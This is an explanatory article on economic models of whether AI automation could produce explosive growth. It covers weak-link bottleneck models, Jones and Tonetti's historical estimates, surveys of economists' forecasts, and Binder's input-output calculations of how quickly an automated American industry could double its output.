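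Automation might also happen too gradually to cause explosive growth. If it raised output ten-thousandfold over eighty years, growth would average only about 12 percent a year. Over thirty-five years, it would average 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think thirty to forty years is the longest plausible delay, and again judge slow automation "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They add that growth would be fastest near the end, when machines took over the last tasks holding up the rest. General-purpose robots are their main example of a technology that could take much longer than other automation.

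Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that diminishing returns to research would prevent explosive growth, because their calculation with digital workers needs no new technology. This argument depends on their estimate of what digital workers would cost. They also consider it "very unlikely" that the laws of physics would prevent explosive growth, since they can't find a physical limit that would stop growth early on, as distinct from a limit on what engineers know how to build. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and regard estimates below 20 percent as unreasonably low.

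### What infinite output means

All these results depend on a degree of automation that the economy has not reached. Trammell and Korinek report that as of 2025, American data showed no sign that capital had become an easy substitute for labour, and the supply chains for robots and computers gave little evidence that explosive growth was coming. They point out that ordinary economic data would give little warning if the acceleration began inside AI research. But this also means that such data can't do much to support the theory.

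The more fundamental objection is that any model in which output becomes infinite must have left something out. Davidson replies that economists design growth models only for a limited range of conditions. Some models with explosive growth also never produce infinite output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers, for instance, growth settles at a constant rate.

Davidson points out that models of steady growth have a similar weakness. Most of those that try to explain technological progress produce constant growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. For example, in the simple model Y = AK^r with A constant, growth is steady only if r is exactly 1. If r is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output eventually becomes infinite. Economists therefore have no simple, reliable model of the past century's constant growth to use instead.

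Davidson's reply is a good reason not to dismiss the models, but it doesn't establish how far growth could accelerate before the models stopped applying. Materials have to be mined and moved, experiments take time, and governments may restrict what companies do. Davidson thinks it less than 50 percent likely that an obstacle of this kind would keep growth below 30 percent, but acknowledges having spent very little time on the question.

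The models make a strong case that labour would no longer limit growth if machines could replace workers at a low enough price. They can't establish the new limit, because it depends on A, the ratio of what a set of machines produces each year to what it costs to build another set. In the example country, growth is 1.5 percent if A is 0.325 and 35 percent if A is 2, and growth theory doesn't determine which value is closer to the truth.

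## Models in which bottlenecks hold growth down

If machines could do almost everything but people still had to do a few necessary tasks, output would depend on how quickly people could do those few. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. In models with weak links, growth can still speed up, but far more slowly than under full automation, and in some it eventually falls below its present rate.

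Computers are the main reason to take these models seriously. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

### Why one slow task matters

Suppose delivering a parcel takes an hour of sorting and an hour of driving. If a machine makes sorting ten times as fast, each parcel takes 1.1 hours of work instead of 2, and the same workforce delivers 82 percent more parcels. Making sorting ten times faster again cuts the time to 1.01 hours and raises deliveries by only another 9 percent. Sorting has then fallen from half the working time to 1 percent of it, so speeding it up further barely raises deliveries. Even instant sorting would only double the original number.

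The economist William Baumol described the same effect across industries, now known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheaper. Productivity grows slowly in nursing and teaching, but hospitals and schools must pay wages that compete with other industries', so their services become relatively expensive. Spending then shifts towards the slow industries, and they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

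The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others and σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more of it relative to the others, so its share of their spending falls. If σ is above 1, they use so much more of it that its share rises. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1, because then no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

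The evidence points to a σ below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of the income of American private business was about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom, 4.3 percent at its height, and only 3.0 percent recently, although firms now use vastly more computing. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures set an upper limit on σ, because firms can replace workers by automating more tasks as well as by making more use of tasks that machines already do.

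Weak links can also make an economy easier to damage. Jones warns that a criminal with a powerful AI might need to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system, so AI could do great harm before it brought most of its benefits.

### What free software would be worth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones first applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They argued that bottlenecks could hold growth down as automation spread, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones and Tonetti build on that work and derive a simple formula for the gain from perfectly automating part of the economy.

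The formula is easiest to derive when σ is one half. Output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where X is the amount of work done on the tasks that AI takes over, Z is the amount done on all other tasks, and a and b are constants that reflect how important each group is. The share of all costs that goes to the first group, s, equals aY/X. If AI makes X unlimited, the term a/X disappears, which reduces 1/Y by the fraction s. Output is therefore multiplied by

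1/(1 - s)

For other values of σ below 1, the gain is this number raised to the power σ/(1 - σ). The table shows how many times larger output becomes and, in parentheses, the extra growth in percent a year if the gain arrives evenly over twenty years.

| Share of costs made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 (0.04) | 1.02 (0.1) | 1.06 (0.3) |
| 33 percent | 1.19 (0.9) | 1.5 (2.0) | 3.4 (6.3) |
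| 50 percent | 1.35 (1.5) | 2 (3.5) | 8 (11.0) |
| 90 percent | 2.7 (5.1) | 10 (12.2) | 1,000 (41.3) |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at one half, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 percent richer, or 0.1 percent a year over two decades. Making half of all costs free would double output, and making 90 percent free would raise it tenfold. Explosive growth, averaging 30 percent a year over the twenty years, would require AI to make more than 99 percent of costs free, assuming other sources continued to add 2 percent a year.

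Small changes in σ have a large effect on output once AI takes over a large part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI automates half of all labour, a share that earns about a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for all work a person could do remotely at a computer. Output rises by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so programmers whose work became free would not move to other jobs. If instead all the released workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the work done on those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 - s). With σ at one half, total output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 - s)². Making software free would then raise output by 4 percent, and automating half of all costs would quadruple it. Automating 90 percent would raise it a hundredfold, which over twenty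 years is growth of about 26 percent a year. Workers would have to retrain and would often be less useful in their new jobs, so the true gain probably lies between the two calculations.

### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use American data to measure how much weak links have mattered. They study private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They set σ at 0.3.

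No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate automation. It listed 100 or more tasks that an industry needed in 1950 and still needs today, such as painting a car body, and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. For private business, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

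Jones and Tonetti then work out how much better people became at the tasks they still did. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. As machines took over some tasks, workers could concentrate on the rest. In the model, this raises productivity by about 2.4 percent a year (the automation rate divided by 1 - σ). The remainder, -0.1 percent a year, covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth apart from machines. Jones and Tonetti don't find this surprising, because they doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than a graduate did in 1950.

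Machines must therefore account for nearly all TFP growth, which averaged 1.2 percent a year. Because only 35 percent of income went to machines, they must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every industry in the study, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker, so the gain comes only later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure the total effect, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that the share of income going to machines would have been almost zero by 2023, instead of 42 percent. TFP growth since 1950 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

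The loss is smaller in the industries where Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987, at about half of TFP growth in retail and software and a fifth in computer manufacturing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation. These estimates depend a good deal on the starting date, because the lost growth accumulates over time.

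The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast firms automated tasks. If the true rate were half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this estimation step the "weak link" in their results.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which improves machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research. This raises output, which pays for more research. Ideas become harder to find as technology advances, in line with the estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

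In the historical scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the computer scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the necessary tasks.

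Jones presented results with slightly faster growth in May 2026. In the historical scenario, people are 15 percent richer in 2060. In the computer scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The American economy is not on that path so far, since private business output grew by only 2.6 percent in 2025. Even if machines began to improve this fast everywhere, we should expect growth to accelerate later than these dates.

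What happens in the long run depends on how many tasks people still do at the end:

| Tasks left to people | Historical scenario | Computer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3 percent for ever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year |

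In the historical scenario, all three cases look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of economic data whether growth would explode, level off or fade.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback in the middle case with a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 - σ)) / growth rate of output

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φ/(1 - Φ) times the growth rate of population. Φ is about 2 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for a Φ of 0.90 and 49 percent for 0.98. The data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these values, so the 19 percent figure is only an illustration.

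### Whether the weak links could disappear sooner

Dominic Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out much of what is special about AI. Coey is responding to the January version of the paper, in which output was only 4 percent above its trend by 2040. In that model, research improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But real companies have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that hold them back, because they spend the most on those tasks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't show AI research speeding itself up.

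Coey also objects that new ideas may not become harder to find as quickly as they did in the historical data, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, and letting AI make people more productive at the tasks they still do. Digital workers may matter less than Coey implies, because the model already counts a machine doing a person's task as automation. They would speed up growth mainly by raising the rate of automation. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

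Jones and Tonetti's March version, published eighteen days after Coey's essay, added the computer scenario. The scenario partly addresses the objection about historical data, since it shows what happens if the whole economy automates faster than before. The model still has a single stock of ideas, so it doesn't address the objections about where companies direct their research or about AI that improves AI.

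Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He agrees that the low σ makes growth slow in the model, but argues that σ will stop mattering once the remaining weak links no longer require human labour, so he focuses on how fast automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, and McCluskey thinks they miss a change that began about a decade ago, when AI systems started to transfer what they learned from one task to another. He expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around the end of this decade.

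The formula for Φ suggests that McCluskey is right to focus on the pace of automation. In the historical scenario, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Φ to about 1.3, while doubling the automation rate would increase it to about 1.8. But for the human share of tasks to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent by 2040, as he forecasts, firms would have to automate about 16 percent of the remaining tasks every year, more than nine times the average since 1950.

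McCluskey's evidence is strongest for work done on a computer, where AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks. He has less evidence that robots will follow as quickly. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 American competition for driverless vehicles. But that technology mostly developed before the recent advances in AI, so it may be a poor guide to how long the next generation of robots will take.

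### What economists expect from AI

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups for forecasts of the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, and 38 people with excellent forecasting records, surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5 percent annual growth. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

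Participants also forecast growth in a rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent a year by 2030 and 3.5 percent by 2050 in this scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent. Both groups' forecasts were far below the explosive threshold.

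Economists' published estimates cover a much wider range. Karger and colleagues cite these:

- Daron Acemoglu, in 2024, estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the near term.
- Alex Arnon, in 2025, estimated that it would make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.
- Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.
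- Anton Korinek, in 2024, modelled an economy after AI matches human abilities, in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year.

Acemoglu's low estimate depends more on how little work he expects AI to take over than on weak links. He argues that most of the tasks AI can already affect are of little value or too hard to automate reliably. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates this by comparing copywriters, who are about 0.17 percent of American workers, with health care, which accounts for 13 percent of employment. If AI learned to do much of the work in health care, education and the skilled trades, Jones and Tonetti's argument about the remaining tasks would still apply, but Acemoglu's estimate would not.

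Karger and colleagues found in their survey that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views on how quickly AI would improve. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. These results are evidence against the explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) that forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect machines to match human abilities and most economists don't.

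Besides bottlenecks, economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and the decades earlier technologies took to change the economy as reasons to expect modest growth. Their growth forecast for rapid progress is close to what the weak-links formula would give. If AI made the tasks behind half of all costs free over twenty years and σ were 0.3, growth would rise from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent a year. But the economists didn't use this formula, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

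Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitical questions underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The geopolitical forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

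Todd's findings are a good reason to give more weight to rapid progress in AI, but they are little evidence on whether economists are wrong about growth. The $100 billion is only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. If weak links were important, we would also expect to see fast progress in AI with little change in overall growth. Judging by the survey, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise a growth forecast by only about one percentage point. To test that judgement, we would need to see how much the economy changes once machines can do most jobs, which has not happened yet.

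### A ceiling or a delay

A weak link limits growth permanently only if machines can never do the task and the economy always needs it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is half a percent a year. Output could still rise a great deal before that. They calculate that perfectly automating 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by 20 to the power σ/(1 - σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This factor is 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and 20 if σ is 0.5. Letting workers move to the remaining tasks would raise output further.

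If machines can eventually do a bottleneck task at a reasonable price, the task only delays growth. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows how long the delay might be. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work, and the world's computing capacity grows by about 22 percent a year. An economy with half a million workers could automate mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. If some physical task required infinite computing, people would always have to do it.

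Bara's numbers are rough guesses, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast computing grows. At the pace Korinek and McKelvey estimate for American AI computing in 2024 and 2025, the same economy could automate physical work after about 16 years. The shortage of memory chips makes such growth unlikely to last that long. Better software could also shorten the delay by reducing the computing each task needs.

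The effect of a bottleneck also depends on what the task is used for. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some tasks for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Patients and parents would feel a shortage of carers and teachers, and the rising cost of care would hold down GDP growth. But a robot factory with no human workers doesn't need a kindergarten to build more robots. Industry could then grow much faster than living standards, as in Trammell and Korinek's model of machines that build machines.

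A bottleneck would slow the growth of productive capacity only if it were in the mining, construction, power generation or manufacturing needed to produce more machines. Electrical wiring could be such a bottleneck, because factories and data centres need electricians. Even if people no longer had to do any of that work, opening a mine or building a chip plant would still take time.

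## What industrial accounts say about the maximum rate

Official accounts of what each industry buys and owns allow a rough estimate of how quickly machines could produce more machines, a question growth theory can't settle. By this estimate, American industry could double its output about once a year if machines did all the work and it otherwise produced things as it does now.

### How industries supply one another

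In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which have a column for each industry listing what it buys from the others. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore, and the column for aircraft manufacturing includes aluminium. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could switch back to making weapons.

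The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables, the latest of which describe 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. Most growth models treat capital as a single quantity, in which a house counts for as much as machine tools of the same value. The tables list them separately, which matters because machine tools, unlike houses, can make more machine tools.

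The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can grow if they put all their surplus output back into production. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and needs no workers. Making one unit of steel a year takes two machines. Making one machine a year takes one machine and half a unit of steel. With four machines, the economy can use two to make one unit of steel a year, which is just enough for the other two to make two new machines a year. The growth rate is therefore 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years.

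No other division of the machines does better. If three made steel and one made machines, the economy would add only one machine a year and have steel left over. If one made steel and three were assigned to making machines, there would be enough steel for only one new machine a year.

Wear and delays both lower the rate. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, four machines lose 0.4 a year, the net gain falls to 1.6, and the growth rate falls to 0.4. Now suppose that machines last for ever but each takes a year to build and install. The machines that start work today then come from the smaller economy of a year ago. If the growth rate is g, that economy was e^(-g) times as large as today's, so

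g = 0.5 × e^(-g)

which gives a growth rate of about 0.35 and a doubling time of about two years.

With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning takes the form

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

where x lists the output of every industry. Mx is what the industries use up in making that output, such as steel and electricity. Wx replaces the capital that wears out. C records how much capital of each kind an industry needs per unit of output, so gCx is the new capital required for every industry to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which the equation balances with nothing left for consumers. Solving it also gives the proportions in which the economy must produce everything, like the even split of machines in the example.

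### American industry without workers

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, applied this method to the United States in a 2026 series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The first part covers 398 industries. It assumes that machines do all the work, and that every industry otherwise keeps using its 2017 methods. These are the growth rates per year, with each row adding one more cost to the row above:

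| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with maintenance | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier minerals and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns. Before consumption, that means growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year and a doubling time of nine to fourteen months.

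Even the lowest rate before consumption is well above the rate in the simple growth model, where a country whose capital was worth about three years' output could grow by about 28 percent a year if it invested everything it produced. The gap is probably mainly because much of a rich country's capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which an economy devoted entirely to expansion would not build. At Binder's maximum rate, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent.

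On Binder's central assumptions, the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate only a little. A mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost without a break. A data centre server, with its share of the building and power supply, costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 workers. With plants running as they do now, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 per year and raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

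Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, but it would nearly double the doubling time. Such an increase is plausible. Humanoid robots now mostly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though makers produce few of them, and the estimate Binder uses for the brain's computing power has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

### Ore and oil

A fast-growing economy would have to mine worse deposits. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, because miners must process twice as much rock when the grade halves. Copper is the most important case among the common metals. Its ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much new copper as people have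 ever mined.

Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, rising to twice as much in an economy five times its present size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times its present size. In the tenfold economy, the ore would contain about 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron, the metal a growing economy needs most, is plentiful. Binder calculates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

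Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the expansion. Increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal could last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

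An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear plants require more capital per unit of electricity. Binder finds that the rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030. These figures don't fit well with the third row of the table, where the rate falls only to 0.70 even though that row is supposed to cover the switch to clean energy.

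The fourth row therefore looks too optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. If construction delays affected the electrified economy in the same way, it would grow at a rate of about 0.40 to 0.44 a year, and output would double in 19 to 21 months. Binder's later essay also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one.

### Waiting for factories, and saving for them

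Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. An economy that grows at 0.8 a year becomes almost five times as large in two years, so tying up materials in a two-year building project forgoes a lot of growth. Binder assumes that materials wait six months on average before a building comes into use, and equipment waits one month. Because builders add materials gradually, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories today take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

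Longer delays slow growth, but it stays far above the rates in the historical record. If the materials in buildings waited two years on average (about four years of construction), the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, assuming no delay for equipment. In the model, builders can make up for slow projects by starting more of them at once.

The effect of consumption is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the owners of the machines want. Binder uses a standard model of how people weigh present against future consumption and gets growth rates of 0.32 to 0.57 a year, or doubling times of about 2.2 to 1.2 years. Binder thinks competition would push saving higher than the model predicts, since a company or country that consumed much of its output would soon fall behind rivals that reinvested theirs.

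If competition didn't have this effect, growth could be considerably slower. Suppose owners reinvested only a fifth of what remained after replacing worn-out capital, and consumer goods took about as much capital to make as other goods. The rates before consumption, 0.59 to 0.95, would fall to about a fifth of those values, and output would rise by 13 to 21 percent a year. That is faster than any large economy has sustained but below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

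### Other countries and a shortcut

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for eighteen OECD members, using coarser data with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39 a year, and most countries fall between 0.45 and 0.68. The United States is at 0.54, a little below the 0.61 in the detailed data, because averaging many products together hides those that need little capital. Binder sets aside Britain and Ireland, whose much higher rates come from faulty or misleading statistics. For example, multinational companies book profits in Ireland from goods they make elsewhere.

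The narrow range suggests that the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But the calculations share a method, so any mistake in it would affect them all. Binder found no reliable data for China, where he expects a somewhat higher rate because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure with a simpler method in *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's 2025 study. They made two estimates of how long automated industry would take to pay back its own cost, and both came to about a year. A payback estimate divides the value of capital by the value of what it produces in a year, without tracking the supplies that pass between industries. A payback time of one year implies a doubling time of a year if new capital must pay for itself before anything can expand, and of about eight months if owners reinvest its output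 continuously. Both are close to Binder's nine to fourteen months.

Davidson and Hadshar's figures for American manufacturing seem to be in billions of dollars instead of trillions. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, private industry as a whole owns about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. The misprint doesn't affect the result, because the payback time depends only on the ratio of capital to output.

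The payback time for one product can be misleading. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, doing work that would otherwise be paid at $30 an hour, would earn back its price in about six weeks. Binder's automated economy still takes about a year to double, because a robot can't make another robot without mines, steelworks and power stations, which take much longer to reproduce. The robot would also earn less as more robots competed for the same work.

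### Starting from today's economy

If machines became able to do all the work in the United States, its economy could not immediately grow at the maximum rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals. In the steel and machine economy, the equivalent would be starting with three machines that make steel and only one that can build machines. That economy would grow by 25 percent a year at first, half the maximum, until it had built enough machines of the right kind.

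In the second part of the series, Binder begins with a simple model of this transition. Investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's output into a small automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate r. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens after

T = ln(1 + rk/f) / r

years, where k is the value of capital per unit of yearly output. With r at 0.6 and k at 3, this takes about four and a half years if investors put in 13 percent of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes twelve and a half years. Investing 130 times as much saves only eight years, because the automated sector soon does most of its own investing.

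Binder then models the transition in detail, with 71 industries and a planner who invests so as to grow as fast as possible while keeping consumption at its present level. Energy production serves as the measure of progress, since every industry needs energy and it is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. Without construction delays, the planner needs this many years to reach each level of energy output:

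| Energy output | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running day and night, and the second takes another 2.3 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output would not shorten the first doubling, because too few factories could make capital goods. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses can't be converted into equipment such as turbines.

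The planner in this model knows in advance what will run short, which real managers don't. Machinery and metals output doubles within months in the model, far faster than American steel output grew during the Second World War. Steel output grew more slowly partly because workers were scarce, which would not be a problem in an automated economy. But the War Production Board also had to discover each bottleneck as it appeared, and a real transition would probably lose time in the same way. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017, and a real transition may start with many more robots and data centres because companies will have had time to build them.

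### Why the maximum rate has fallen since 1947

In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if it replaced the 2017 methods wherever others would suit robots better, but used only what engineers had already built or used somewhere. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

Some of the increase comes from leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With construction sped up to the fastest pace builders have already achieved, this raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is more confident in this step than in the others. Another gain comes from running every factory more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, although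 Binder thinks better management and equipment could close only about a third of this gap.

Fast growth also favours cheap capital that wears out quickly. The yearly cost of using a machine is roughly its price times the sum of investors' required return and the rate at which it wears out. Suppose one machine costs $100 and loses 3 percent of its value a year, and another does the same job for $70 but loses 10 percent. At a required return of 5 percent, the durable machine costs $8 a year to use and the flimsy one $10.50. If the economy grows at 0.8 a year and investors require a return equal to that growth rate, the durable machine costs $83 a year and the flimsy one $63. Engineers don't know how much cheaper they could make most capital goods in this way. Binder's upper limits for each type are rough estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

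Older production methods could add still more, because by Binder's calculation the von Neumann growth rate of the United States has more than halved since 1947. Over the same period, American workers became several times as productive. Both changes happened because companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital used to produce each unit of output.

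In the steel and machine economy, for example, suppose the original way of making a unit of steel takes two machines and fifty workers, and a newer way takes five machines and five workers. Output per worker in steelmaking rises tenfold, which is a great improvement where labour is scarce. But if labour is free, the economy needs seven machines instead of four to make two new ones a year, and its maximum growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.29. A country with cheap robots might therefore do better to go back to the older method, with robots in place of the fifty workers.

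Binder tested this by letting the model choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 products that had stayed similar enough to compare. For heavy industrial materials, the model mostly chose the oldest methods. With only the products that are safest to compare, and without what human workers need, the growth rate is 1.12 a year. With all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived capital, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84. The higher figures depend on much weaker comparisons between old and new products, and the 1947 capital data are partly guesswork because Binder had to borrow the mix of assets from 1963.

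If Binder is right, the economy was getting worse at reproducing its own capital the whole time that output per person was growing at a steady 2 percent. On this account, nobody noticed the long decline because the scarcity of workers limited growth much more. The steady growth would therefore not show that the economy was getting better at expanding.

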